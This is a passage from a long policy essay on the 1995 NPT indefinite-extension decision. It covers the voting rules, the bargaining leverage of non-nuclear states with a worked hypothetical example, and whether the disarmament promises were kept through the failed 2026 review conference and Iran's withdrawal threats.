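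The delegates agreed to put all the proposals on one ballot, so that nobody could gain by submitting a proposal first. This also blocked an early vote on indefinite extension alone, which Russia had suggested holding on the first day. If no proposal received 90 votes, they would drop the one with the fewest and vote again. They could not agree whether to start dropping proposals after the first round or the second, which would decide how long a rolling extension stayed available as a second choice.

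Dhanapala had until 26 April to find a solution, and told the press that day that the two sides were "very strongly entrenched". The conference adopted a rule on 10 May, when everyone knew there would be no vote. The rule provided for a simultaneous written ballot but did not settle whether governments would vote in secret.

Neither side's position is clear evidence of how a secret vote would have gone. Dhanapala and Rydell say that even some countries ready to support indefinite extension wanted secrecy, to assert their independence. But ACRONYM noticed that few Western delegates wanted to put the question to a vote, because they were not sure they would win. William Potter, an American scholar who served in Kyrgyzstan's delegation, later doubted that supporters could have counted on every pledge in a secret ballot. By 11 May, indefinite extension had 21 more sponsors than the number of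 votes it needed, so at least 22 sponsors would have had to abandon their public position for it to fail, assuming that no other state voted for it.

### Bandung

The non-aligned states had enough members to defeat indefinite extension if they voted together. Graham said the United States aimed to prevent them from taking a common position, because if they had united against it, "there was no way we could have won the vote". He therefore dealt with the members individually.

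Their foreign ministers met in Bandung from 25 to 27 April. Jurschewsky thought the meeting so important that he told colleagues to get someone into the room, although he knew this was not allowed. South Africa continued to support indefinite extension despite heavy criticism, and the ministers left without a common position on either the extension or the voting method.

Better timing might have helped, but the non-nuclear states had serious disagreements. The Acronym Institute's *Executive Summary* (1995) observes that the non-aligned countries were divided on the extension and fairly united on disarmament, while the Western states were united on the extension and divided on disarmament. Egypt and the other Arab states cared most about Israel. Nigeria, which saw itself as a leader of Africa, resented South Africa's new influence. Many members had no nuclear industry and thought the subject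 had little to do with them, and ACRONYM says they were happy to exchange their support for trade favours and aid. Potter recalled that smaller delegations often cared more about practical questions, such as the damage from uranium mining, than about how long the treaty would last.

A government that took aid in return for its vote was using leverage too, but doing so made it harder for the other non-aligned states to get concessions on disarmament.

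### A worked example of the credibility problem

Even a united group would have had to make a threat that others believed. This example uses invented numbers. Suppose that 95 of the treaty's 178 members want a binding promise from the nuclear-weapon states not to use nuclear weapons against them. The other 83, including the nuclear-weapon states, want indefinite extension without such a promise. Each of the 95 makes these assumptions:

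- Keeping the treaty is worth 100 units, and the promise is worth 20.
- A five-year extension would cost 4 units, because some neighbours would begin to prepare for the treaty's end.
- It would also give a 40 per cent chance of obtaining the promise at the next vote, whereas indefinite extension would give no further chance.

The nuclear-weapon states would lose 15 units by making the promise, 30 if the conference chose a five-year extension and 80 if the treaty lapsed. If the conference failed to decide but the treaty continued, they would lose 10 from the legal uncertainty.

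The 95 non-nuclear states could threaten to let the treaty lapse unless the nuclear-weapon states made the promise. But if the nuclear-weapon states refused, carrying out the threat would mean that each of the 95 gave up 100 units because it had failed to gain 20. None of them would do this, and the nuclear-weapon states know it.

A threat to vote for the five-year extension could work. Each of the 95 would expect to gain 0.4 × 20 = 8 units and lose 4, so each would do better by carrying out the threat than by accepting indefinite extension with no promise. The nuclear-weapon states would rather make the promise and lose 15 units than lose 30. However, if the chance of success at the next vote were below 20 per cent, the expected gain from the short extension would be smaller than the loss, and this threat would fail too. The example also assumes that a later conference could lawfully extend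 the treaty again.

The short extension needs 90 votes, so the result depends on how many of the 95 states vote together. It can also depend on the default rule.

| Votes | If the treaty continues without a decision | If the treaty lapses without a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 95 for five years, 83 for indefinite extension | The nuclear-weapon states make the promise | The nuclear-weapon states make the promise |
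| 70 for five years, 88 for indefinite extension, 20 abstain | They refuse | They make the promise only if they think a lapse is more than 19 per cent likely |
| 60 for five years, 103 for indefinite extension, 15 abstain | They refuse | They refuse |

The default rule does not matter when the group is united, because the group can then pass the short extension itself, or when it is badly divided, because indefinite extension then passes anyway.

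The middle row is a deadlock. If the treaty continues by default, the nuclear-weapon states lose 10 units in a deadlock, less than the 15 they would lose by making the promise. If it lapses by default, they risk losing 80, so the promise is worth making once the chance of a lapse exceeds 15/80, or about 19 per cent. But only two of the states that abstain or want five years need to change their votes to save the treaty, and each would rather do so than lose 100 units. The supporters of indefinite extension could also save it by accepting five years, but 20 of them would have to switch. The nuclear-weapon states can therefore reasonably expect the other side to give way first.

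### How the example compares with 1995

In the autumn of 1994, the nuclear-weapon states had reason to fear a situation like those in the first or second row of the table. By early May 1995, they were in the situation in the third row. Most of the concessions came between those dates, which fits the idea that the non-nuclear states' leverage depended on uncertainty about the vote.

The supporters also behaved as though a shorter extension was a more realistic danger than a lapse. According to Selezneva, Russia's Security Council told its delegation a month before the conference to seek indefinite extension, with rolling 25-year periods as a fallback. Grigory Berdennikov worried that undecided states would see indefinite extension as extreme and come to favour a compromise. Graham told Dhanapala that the United States would vote only for indefinite extension, though it could accept being outvoted.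 If the non-aligned states had agreed on rolling periods early, they might have split the two governments that led the campaign.

The default rule was harder to use as leverage. If Graham was right that the treaty would continue without a decision, a deadlock would have been embarrassing but would not have ended the treaty. Egypt and Syria suggested suspending the conference and meeting again later, which might have kept the question open while the treaty stayed in force. Selezneva lists no other country as supporting the idea.

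The example leaves out the value of broad agreement. Selezneva reports that American officials worried that a narrow majority would lack political and moral authority, although Graham later said they would have been happy to win by one vote. Because Dhanapala wanted to avoid a vote, a minority could still bargain after Canada had its 90 signatures, as Egypt did over the Middle East resolution. Egypt's threat to ask for a vote was credible because doing so would not have put the treaty at risk. It could have made the same threat over any decision that others badly wanted to make without a vote, so the end date mattered here mainly because it forced the conference to make a decision.

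The non-nuclear states that most wanted to keep their leverage did not have the votes to do so. To keep a future vote, they needed 90 states to choose a limited extension, but the proposal for rolling extensions had 14 sponsors. Many of the other non-nuclear states had decided that a permanent treaty was worth more to them than another chance to bargain. It is therefore misleading to say that the non-nuclear states as a group gave their leverage away.

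### What a vote in 2020 might have done

Berdennikov said in 2018 that, given the state of world politics, he was almost sure the treaty would not have survived a decision in 2020, when a 25-year extension would have expired. He had opposed any end date back in 1995, and his prediction is much more plausible for a treaty that needed a new vote to continue than for one that renewed itself unless a majority objected. But his concern about world politics was reasonable, since Russia and the United States campaigned together for extension in 1995 and it is hard to imagine them doing so in 2020.

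At the same meeting, Graham doubted that rolling periods would have produced more disarmament. He blamed later setbacks on the US Senate, Pakistan and relations between Washington and Moscow, and thought they would have happened anyway. He may have underestimated the effect of a scheduled vote. In 1993 he had used the vote due in 1995 to change his government's policy on nuclear testing, and a vote in 2020 might have given some later official the same argument.

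The record of 1995 suggests when that official's argument would have begun to matter, though not whether the official would have won. The concessions that can be linked to the 1995 vote all came within about two years of it. If that pattern had repeated, a 2020 deadline would have had little effect before 2018, and non-nuclear states would have waited more than two decades for their leverage to return.

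## Whether the promises of 1995 were kept

Once the treaty was permanent, the non-nuclear states could no longer withhold their votes for extension, and they could hold governments to their promises only through the reviews. The nuclear-weapon states kept the one disarmament promise that had a deadline when they finished negotiating the test ban in 1996. They also cut their arsenals heavily for nearly two decades. But by December 2026, the test ban was still not in force, serious talks on fissile material had not begun, the Middle East had no zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and three review conferences in a row had ended without agreement.

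### Nuclear testing

Decision 2 called for "utmost restraint" on testing until the ban took effect. China tested a weapon on 15 May 1995, four days after the conference adopted the decision, and again in August. On 13 June the new French president, Jacques Chirac, announced that France would resume testing. It carried out six tests in the Pacific between September 1995 and January 1996, despite protests from Australia, New Zealand and Japan.

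Neither government had clearly broken its word, since the members had never agreed on what restraint meant. Both said they would still sign a test ban in 1996, and in August 1995 France backed a ban on explosions of any size, which was stricter than its earlier position. But the non-nuclear states had learned within a week of the extension that the promise of restraint gave them little protection.

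The negotiators in Geneva met the deadline with difficulty. India, which was outside the NPT, blocked the finished text in August 1996, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, where a majority could adopt it. The treaty opened for signature on 24 September, and all five nuclear-weapon states signed that day.

Bringing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty into force has proved much harder. It takes effect only when 44 named states with nuclear technology have ratified it. Nine have not, including China, Russia and the United States (Kimball, 2026, *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*). The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

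Because the treaty is not yet in force, no one can request an on-site inspection. In February 2026 American officials alleged that China had secretly set off an explosion equivalent to about ten tons of TNT on 22 June 2020. According to the Arms Control Association's *An Action Agenda for Renewing Action On the NPT's Disarmament Pillar*, signals picked up by the treaty's monitoring network neither confirm nor rule out a test. An inspection might have helped settle the matter. President Trump had already threatened in October 2025 to resume American testing "on an equal basis".

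Even so, the test ban achieved more than its legal status suggests. States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before it opened for signature. None of the five nuclear-weapon states has announced one since China's last, in July 1996. At the 2026 review conference, the United States tried to remove support for the test-ban treaty from the draft outcome, but most members insisted on keeping it (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*).

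### Fissile material and security assurances

Decision 2 promised the "immediate commencement" of talks on a treaty to ban production of fissile material for weapons. The talks were to take place in the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that acts only by consensus. The conference did not set up a committee until August 1998, after India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons, and the committee met for only a few weeks. In 2009 the conference agreed on a work programme that included the talks, but Pakistan then blocked them, objecting that a ban on new production would leave India with larger existing stocks. The 1995 package had left open how to deal with existing stocks.

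The United States, Russia, Britain and France have each declared that they no longer produce fissile material for weapons, but China has not. The first draft at the 2026 review conference mentioned halts to production, but the final draft did not, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

The promise on security assurances committed members only to consider further steps, so it would have been hard to break. No global treaty gives non-nuclear states binding assurances. The nuclear-weapon states have instead given them to members of some nuclear-weapon-free zones. All five have done so for Latin America, but the United States has not ratified its assurances to Africa and the South Pacific.

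The language has become weaker over time. *Experts Assess NPT Review Conference* (Meyer, Jáquez and colleagues, 2026), a set of short essays by five diplomats, reports that an early draft in 2026 recognised a "right" of non-nuclear states to legally binding assurances, while a later one acknowledged only their "interest" in them. If Graham was right that Washington could have accepted a binding promise in 1995, the non-nuclear states missed their best chance to get one.

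### Warheads in 1995 and now

Decision 2 set no numerical targets for reducing arsenals, so whether states kept their promise to reduce them depends partly on which warheads one counts. The total inventory includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, the military stockpile includes only warheads available for use, and the deployed force includes only those on missiles or at bases with aircraft ready to carry them.

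Figures for 1995 are rough, especially for Russia. *Historical nuclear weapons stockpiles and nuclear tests by country*, a compilation of published estimates, puts Russia's arsenal at 27,000 warheads that year. The American stockpile was 10,904, and Brookings' *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996* (1998) lists another 3,635 retired American warheads. Together the two countries therefore had about 41,500 warheads, close to the 40,000 that Malaysia's delegate cited at the conference. Brookings also estimates that 11,385 Russian warheads had been retired. If the 27,000 includes them, the five nuclear-weapon states had perhaps 28,000 usable warheads.

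| Warheads worldwide | 1995 | 2013 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total inventory | Just over 40,000 | More than 17,000 | 12,187 |
| Military stockpiles | Perhaps 28,000 | More than 10,000 | 9,745 |
| Deployed | No comparable count | About 4,400 | 4,012 |

*Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) provides the figures for 2013, and *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) provides those for 2026. START I is the best guide to deployed weapons in the 1990s. It gave the United States and Russia until December 2001 to reduce their long-range forces to 6,000 warheads each under its counting rules. New START later set a limit of 1,550 each.

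The total number of nuclear warheads has fallen by about 70 per cent since 1995. The two largest arsenals, which were no smaller in 1995 than in 1970, now together hold about 10,500 warheads.

Since 2013, however, nearly all the reduction has come from dismantling warheads that were already retired. Military stockpiles have barely shrunk, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that they grew by about 130 warheads during 2025. Their count of deployed warheads rose by about 100, partly because they revised their estimate for Russia. China had about 250 warheads in 2013 and has about 620 now. Britain had planned to cut its stockpile to about 180 by the mid-2020s, but in 2021 it raised its ceiling from 225 to 260.

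Kristensen and Korda think states may soon add new warheads faster than they dismantle old ones, in which case the total would start to rise too. The nuclear-weapon states therefore have a good case that they kept this promise until about 2013, but it is hard to see how they have kept it since.

### The Middle East conference

The Middle East resolution had not made anyone responsible for creating the zone. In 2000 the review conference called on Israel by name to join the treaty, a step the Arab states had been denied in 1995. But they did not get a process for creating the zone until 2010, when Egypt made one a condition of agreeing to that year's outcome.

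The members then asked the UN Secretary-General and the resolution's three sponsors, the United States, Russia and Britain, to convene a regional conference in 2012. Finland offered to host it, and a Finnish diplomat, Jaakko Laajava, spent a year trying to agree on terms with the region's governments. Israel had not agreed to attend. In November 2012 the United States announced that the conference could not take place as planned, and the following April Egypt walked out of a preparatory meeting in protest.

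The draft outcome of the 2015 review conference would have required the Secretary-General to convene the regional conference by 1 March 2016, even if the region's governments had not agreed on an agenda. The United States, supported by Britain and Canada, rejected the deadline and these terms, and the review conference ended without an agreed document.

The Arab states then took the proposal to the UN General Assembly, where they needed only a majority. In December 2018 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to hold a one-week session every year until the participants completed a treaty establishing the zone (decision reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The first session took place in November 2019. IPS's *Despite Halting Progress, UN Continues its Push for a Nuclear-Weapons-Free Zone* (2019) asked whether the idea, which had been before UN committees since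 1974, was realistic without Israeli and American support.

Attendance has otherwise been good. In November 2025, all of the 24 states invited as members except Israel and Comoros took part in the sixth session, according to UNIDIR's *Sixth Session of the Conference on the Establishment of a Middle East*. The United States was the only nuclear-weapon state that did not send observers. The participants discussed security assurances, ways to settle disputes and links with other nuclear-weapon-free zones. The Oman Observer's *Oman chairs conference on ME zone free of WMD* (2026) reported that the seventh session was under way in New York on 17 November 2026, with Oman in the chair.

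These meetings may produce a useful draft, but they cannot create the zone promised in 1995 unless Israel joins. They also take place outside the NPT, because the Arab states made progress only after they took the issue out of the review conferences, where any member could block it.

### Six review conferences

Six review conferences have met since 1995 to judge how far members had carried out their promises.

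| Conference | Agreed outcome | Main obstacle to agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Thirteen practical steps on disarmament | |
| 2005 | None | The status of the promises made in 1995 and 2000 |
| 2010 | A 64-point action plan | |
| 2015 | None | The terms for a Middle East conference |
| 2022 | None | References to a Ukrainian nuclear plant occupied by Russia |
| 2026 | None | A paragraph naming Iran |

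The thirteen steps of 2000 went further than Decision 2 and included an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals. The steps also called for early entry into force of the test ban, a fissile material treaty within five years and further cuts by Russia and the United States. They supported two existing agreements between those countries, START II and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. In June 2002 the United States left the missile defence treaty, and Russia declared the next day that it was no longer bound by START II, which had never entered into force.

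South Africa had intended the principles of 1995 as a standard for every later review conference, but in 2005 the members could not agree on whether to use one. By then the George W. Bush administration did not want the conference to judge its conduct by the thirteen steps, while Egypt and other non-aligned states insisted that earlier promises still counted. The members spent more than half of the four-week conference on its agenda and other procedural questions, which left little time for the review itself.

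The 2010 conference was the last to succeed. Its action plan covered disarmament, inspections, nuclear energy and the Middle East, and repeated the calls for a test ban and a fissile material treaty. Hassan Elbahtimy, a nuclear policy researcher, recalls spontaneous applause when the members adopted it. But the plan also shows a limit of the process, because the members were asking for some of the same things for the third time.

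In 2022 Russia alone prevented agreement. It objected to passages in the draft about the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which its troops had seized that March. The European Leadership Network's *When the cornerstone cracks* notes that the conference had otherwise come close to consensus, though disputes about disarmament, compliance and regional security underlay the one over Ukraine.

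### The last day of the 2026 conference

The 2026 conference opened two months after the United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran. The American delegation wanted the outcome to mention Iran's failure to comply with its inspection agreement. Iran wanted it to condemn the attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under international inspection. An earlier draft had addressed the attacks.

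The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated his first draft unusually early to allow more time for bargaining. He cut it from 13 pages to eight by the last version, removing passages on North Korea, the safety principles for Zaporizhzhia, and American nuclear weapons stationed in allied countries. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that the last draft appeared at midnight at the start of the final day, with only one paragraph still in brackets. That paragraph dealt with compliance in general but ended by stating that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

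The United States insisted on keeping the sentence about Iran, and Iran refused to accept it. Viet could have forced one of them to object in public by putting the text to the conference. He chose to stay neutral and announced on 22 May that he would not put it forward. "No one [state] blocked consensus," he told reporters afterwards. The United States said it would have accepted the draft as it stood, and blamed Iran.

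Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observes that the last three conferences each deadlocked over a single regional issue and argues that these meetings should not focus on such issues. The observation is accurate about the last day of each conference, but Iran was the last obstacle in 2026 partly because Viet had already removed so many others. For example, Russia had opposed language on North Korea and Zaporizhzhia, and cutting that language angered South Korea, Japan and several European governments. Elbahtimy thinks other disagreements could also have brought down the compromise, and he noticed that few of the treaty's usual supporters were still eager to save the weakened text.

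On 25 November, Khotcholava (2026) found in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, an assessment for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), that divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses had continued after the conference. A different sentence about Iran is therefore unlikely to have restored agreement on much else.

The practice of deciding by consensus explains much of this record. In 1995 a majority could decide how long the treaty would last. The rules of the review conferences allow a two-thirds vote when every effort at consensus has failed, but members have never used one to adopt a final document. In practice, a conference can therefore record that a government broke a promise only if that government agrees. The non-nuclear states had gained more frequent reviews, but at these they could not rely on their majority as they could in 1995.

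### Attempts to reform the reviews

In 2022 the members set up a working group on improving the review process. It met in Vienna in July 2023 but did not agree on any recommendations. Viet told delegates in 2026 that the treaty's machinery had not been updated for about 26 years and was starting to creak.

The main proposal in 2026 was a modest one, that nuclear-weapon states would present reports on how they were carrying out the treaty and answer questions from other members. Earlier drafts required this in every five-year cycle. According to Elbahtimy, the last draft limited it to the next cycle, dropped the words "interactive discussion" and moved the presentations to a "private plenary", which probably meant excluding civil society and international organisations. In the essays by Meyer and colleagues, Gaukhar Mukhatzhanova of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation still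 counts the loss of this reform among the most serious results of the failure, because even the weak version would have been new.

The United States tried to save the section on reviews by proposing that members adopt it as a separate decision. Japan agreed, but Russia opposed the idea and China objected to picking out one part of a package. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) adds that Iran helped block the proposal. Combining several texts had helped Dhanapala avoid a vote in 1995, but in 2026 it meant that a dispute about Iran also stopped a largely unrelated reform.

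The Netherlands and other states had suggested a shorter cycle, with two preparatory meetings instead of three and the next review conference in 2030. That proposal also failed. Preparatory meetings will take place in 2028, 2029 and 2030, before a conference in New York in 2031. An American delegate said at the close that members may have witnessed "the end of the relevancy of the Review Conference process".

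### Did permanence remove the incentive?

Critics of the 1995 decision blame it for the broken promises. Paul Meyer, a former Canadian ambassador for disarmament, writes that many non-nuclear states may feel "buyers' remorse" over indefinite extension because it has given them little leverage over the nuclear-weapon states. In this view, the nuclear-weapon states negotiated seriously while they needed votes and lost the incentive to do so once the treaty was permanent.

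The drafting in 2026 gives the critics some of their best evidence. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states, which were quarrelling about almost everything else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. They would not accept a call to begin negotiations, or even to treat discussions as urgent. The final draft called on them instead for "constructive dialogue" that could help future arms control talks. The members also dropped a statement that indefinite extension did not mean indefinite possession of nuclear weapons, a point China itself had made when the treaty became permanent. Rivalry among the five cannot easily explain why they agreed on these deletions.

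Defenders of the treaty point first to the smaller arsenals and blame the later setbacks on the breakdown of relations between the great powers. Chatham House contrasts 2026 with the review conference of 1985, when the American and Soviet arsenals were near their peak but the two countries still cooperated to reach agreement. Adam Scheinman, a former American envoy on non-proliferation, argues in the essays by Meyer and colleagues that the treaty's political process failed in 2026, not the treaty itself. NTI's *Risky Business* credits the treaty and the wider system around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. This is a good reason to value the NPT, but less clearly a reason to make it permanent, since a treaty with renewable terms might have done the same.

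The two sides even interpret the same behaviour differently. Most non-nuclear states were ready to accept the final draft in 2026, although it contained little of what they wanted. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* (2026) treats this as a sign of their commitment to the treaty. A critic could reply that they had no way to demand more. Both may be true, because a state that values a treaty highly and cannot threaten to end it has little bargaining power.

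### What the timing suggests

If the treaty's permanence was the main cause, the nuclear-weapon states should have become less willing to disarm soon after May 1995, even while relations among them were good. If rivalry was the main cause, disarmament should have slowed when relations worsened, whether or not the treaty had an end date. Warhead totals allow a rough comparison of the two explanations.

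| Period | Average fall in total warheads per year | Duration of the treaty | Relations between Washington and Moscow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 to 1995 | About 3,300 | End of first term approaching | Improving rapidly |
| 1995 to 2013 | About 1,300 | Permanent | Mixed but often cooperative |
| 2013 to 2026 | Less than 400 | Permanent | Increasingly hostile |

Reductions slowed after 1995, as the critics would expect, but the earlier pace owed much to the end of the Cold War. The United States had stopped making new warheads by mid-1990, according to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, and the two START treaties were complete by January 1993. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also had a 25-year limit in the 1970s and early 1980s, but the approaching decision on its future did not visibly restrain the world's arsenals, which grew to more than 70,000 warheads. Relations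 between the two largest powers therefore explain warhead numbers better than the treaty's duration does.

The critics have a stronger case for the years from 1999 to 2005. The US Senate rejected the test ban and the Bush administration backed away from the thirteen steps when the United States had no equal rival and relations with Russia were tolerable, so great-power rivalry is a poor explanation for either decision. American officials also had no upcoming vote on the NPT's future to give them a reason to object to these decisions. If the members had chosen a five-year extension in 1995, the Senate would have rejected the test ban about six months before another decision on the treaty. With a 25-year extension, the next decision would still have been two decades away.

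Governments took some later steps shortly before or during review conferences, which suggests that the reviews put some pressure on them. The Russian parliament approved START II and the test ban in the ten days before the 2000 conference opened. The United States and Russia signed New START 25 days before the 2010 conference, and Britain disclosed the maximum size of its warhead stockpile for the first time during that conference. But START I had expired in December 2009, so the United States and Russia already needed a replacement. Britain also raised that maximum in March 2021, when members expected a review conference later that year. As with the concessions before the 1995 vote, the timing is better evidence that diplomats wanted good news to announce than that a conference changed how many weapons their governments kept.

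A renewable treaty would have given its members limited leverage over some of the other promises. Pakistan blocked the fissile material talks, India helped keep the test ban from entering into force, and Israel refused to attend the Middle East conference. None of the three belongs to the NPT, so none would have had a vote to trade or a membership to lose. The members could have used a renewal vote to make the United States press Israel harder, but Egypt tried that only weeks before the 1995 vote, and Israel did not change its position.

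## Whether permanent agreements last longer than those with an end date

Supporters of indefinite extension expected it to make the NPT more durable, because members would have no reason to prepare for a lapse. The treaty has lasted 31 years beyond its first term, and only one state has left. But no state left during the first term, and other arms control agreements without an end date have collapsed.

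### Who has joined and who has left

Brazil joined the NPT in 1998 and Cuba in 2002. Djibouti, Oman and the United Arab Emirates, which in 1995 had objected to being listed with Israel, had all joined by January 1997. This growth is weak evidence about the effect of permanence. The treaty gained 37 members in the five years before the 1995 decision, when its future was still open, and about a dozen in the three decades since, because few states remained outside.

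The exact number of treaty members is uncertain. Botes (2025), in *Keynote address by DM Alvin Botes at UNISA NPT Seminar*, gave it as 191, while the Arms Control Association counts 190. The difference almost certainly comes from whether North Korea is counted.

North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the treaty on 12 March 1993 and suspended it on 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving at once, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the three months' notice. Other governments replied that it had to give a new three months' notice, which would have run out in April 2003. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

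The treaty's members have never agreed on whether North Korea properly left. For years the chairs of NPT meetings kept its name plate behind their desk rather than display it or throw it away. China prevented the Security Council from acting on the withdrawal. In *A World Without the NPT Redux* (2020), Joseph Pilat, who advised the American delegation in 1995, lists an exit "without serious consequences" among the main challenges to the treaty.

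An end date would probably have made little difference in North Korea's case, because it used the withdrawal clause, which would have stayed in the treaty under every 1995 proposal.

### Iran's threat to leave

Iran has threatened to withdraw from the treaty too. American and Israeli forces attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, and the two countries went to war with Iran again in February 2026. That September, Iranian lawmakers sent a withdrawal bill to parliament's presiding board, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Hossein Ali Haji Deligani, who submitted the bill, argued that membership now brought the country only harm.

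Not all of his colleagues agreed. Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026), an Egyptian report, also quotes Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of the parliament's national security committee. He said Iran would not withdraw, on instructions from more senior officials. He thought a state should leave only once it has a nuclear weapon, and that even debating withdrawal could cause further harm.

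The threat remained open through the autumn:

- On 29 September, Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026) reported that the deputy speaker, Ali Nikzad, had said parliament would consider the proposal.
- In mid-November a senior member called withdrawal a "serious national demand", in the words of Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026).
- On 23 November the committee's chairman, Ebrahim Azizi, said that parliament would quickly pass an exit law once the country's leaders decided to leave, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026).

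Iran was therefore still a member in late November, and its leaders had not announced a decision. A law alone would not end its membership, because Iran would also have to give formal notice.

Ardestani's objection explains much of the hesitation. A country that gives three months' notice warns its enemies before it has gained anything by leaving, and Iran's enemies have already bombed it twice over its nuclear programme. Staying in also restricts Iran less than it once did. The International Atomic Energy Agency says it has lost continuity of knowledge over Iran's enriched uranium, so it can no longer confirm where all of it is.

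### Leaving as a form of pressure

Iran's complaint concerns its own security, but the political scientists Joelien Pretorius and Tom Sauer argue that states could also leave the treaty to promote disarmament. In *When is it legitimate to abandon the NPT?* (2022), they hold that the non-nuclear states gave up an important means of pressure in 1995, and that withdrawal has since become a possible way to regain some of it.

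They borrow from the economist Albert Hirschman, who observed that dissatisfied members of an organisation can complain or leave. They think decades of complaints at review conferences have achieved too little, so leaving becomes a reasonable next step. Threatening to leave can also make other members listen.

One state leaving by itself would look like North Korea, so Pretorius and Sauer imagine a large group leaving together. Its members would have good records with inspectors and belong to a nuclear-weapon-free zone or to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. They would give the failure of Article VI as their reason for leaving. Since they would still be bound not to acquire nuclear weapons, the blame would fall on the states that have them.

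The legal grounds for leaving the treaty are arguable. Slow disarmament is hardly one of the "extraordinary events" that the withdrawal clause requires, but the clause lets the departing state judge that for itself. The general law of treaties also allows members to suspend or end a treaty after a serious breach by another party. Pretorius and Sauer accept, however, that the nuclear-weapon states would deny any breach and point to their smaller arsenals.

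Sergio Duarte, a Brazilian diplomat who presided over the 2005 review conference, objected that states leaving the treaty would lose the only legal commitment to disarm that the nuclear-weapon states have made to them. Pretorius and Sauer reply that staying has a drawback too, because membership helps the five nuclear-weapon states present their arsenals as legitimate. Their reply is fair if the commitment is producing nothing, but less persuasive if relations among the five improve and Article VI becomes useful again.

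A harder objection is that, under the standard agreement between a non-nuclear member and the International Atomic Energy Agency, inspections last only as long as the state belongs to the NPT. Pretorius and Sauer think that states could attach these agreements to the ban treaty instead. Pilat doubts this, arguing that safeguards draw their authority from the NPT. He also notes that the ban treaty does not require the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, unless a state already has one. The states that oppose the ban treaty also carry out most of the nuclear activity that the agency inspects. Harries (2021), in *Response*, called it "reckless" to attack one of the few remaining foundations of arms control.

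Pilat has the stronger argument about a general collapse. A few dozen states with no reactors could leave without much effect on inspections. The proposal's main weakness is that, for the same reason, their departure would not alarm anyone. If another treaty still barred them from ever building a bomb, the nuclear-weapon states would lose little security. They would lose some legitimacy, but the plan works only if they care about that more than they have seemed to at recent review conferences. If the departing states were free to build weapons, the threat would be much stronger, but they would endanger their neighbours first.

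Pretorius and Sauer acknowledge that formal withdrawal has little official support. Most non-nuclear states seem as unwilling to risk the treaty as they were in 1995.

### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

Many of these states instead supported a new treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in July 2017. It bans its members from developing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and makes no distinction between states that already have them and states that do not. The nuclear-weapon states boycotted the negotiations. The treaty entered into force in January 2021, and more than 70 states had joined by the end of 2025.

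Pretorius and Sauer call the ban treaty a form of "exit without exiting". Its supporters remained in the NPT but took disarmament to a forum where the nuclear-weapon states could not block them, much as the Arab states did with the Middle East zone. Whether this weakens the NPT is disputed, and Pretorius's own accounts differ. Pretorius (2017) wrote that the ban treaty, whether it succeeded or failed, would not erode the NPT, because the nuclear-weapon states were already eroding it. Five years later, she and Sauer wrote that creating the ban treaty had withdrawn some of the consent on which the NPT rests.

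So far the earlier view fits the record better, since no member of the ban treaty has left the NPT. The ban treaty may have reduced the pressure to leave by giving frustrated governments an alternative, though nobody can know what they would have done without it.

Article 17 gives the new ban treaty unlimited duration, even though its drafters included many of the governments that most resented the permanence of the NPT. It also makes leaving harder. A state must give 12 months' notice instead of the NPT's three, and if it is fighting a war when the notice runs out, it remains bound until the war ends. In 1995 these governments evidently objected to making an unequal treaty permanent, since they accepted permanence when every member was bound by the same ban.

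The nuclear weapons ban treaty's first review conference ended on 4 December 2026 with a declaration adopted by consensus, as Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reported. Governments agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund. The NPT's review conference had failed that May, but consensus was easier to reach at the ban treaty's conference because every nuclear-armed state was absent.

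### Two permanent treaties that ended

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972 to limit defences against long-range missiles, so that neither side could hope to strike first and survive retaliation. Article XV gave the treaty unlimited duration and allowed either party to leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Article XIV required a joint review every five years. The NPT has had the same combination of unlimited duration and regular reviews since 1995.

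President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on 13 December 2001, and the treaty ended six months later. The notice referred to states and other groups seeking weapons of mass destruction and the missiles to deliver them. The American government wanted to build defences the treaty prohibited, and it faced no rival of equal power. Russia called the decision a mistake but did little to resist it.

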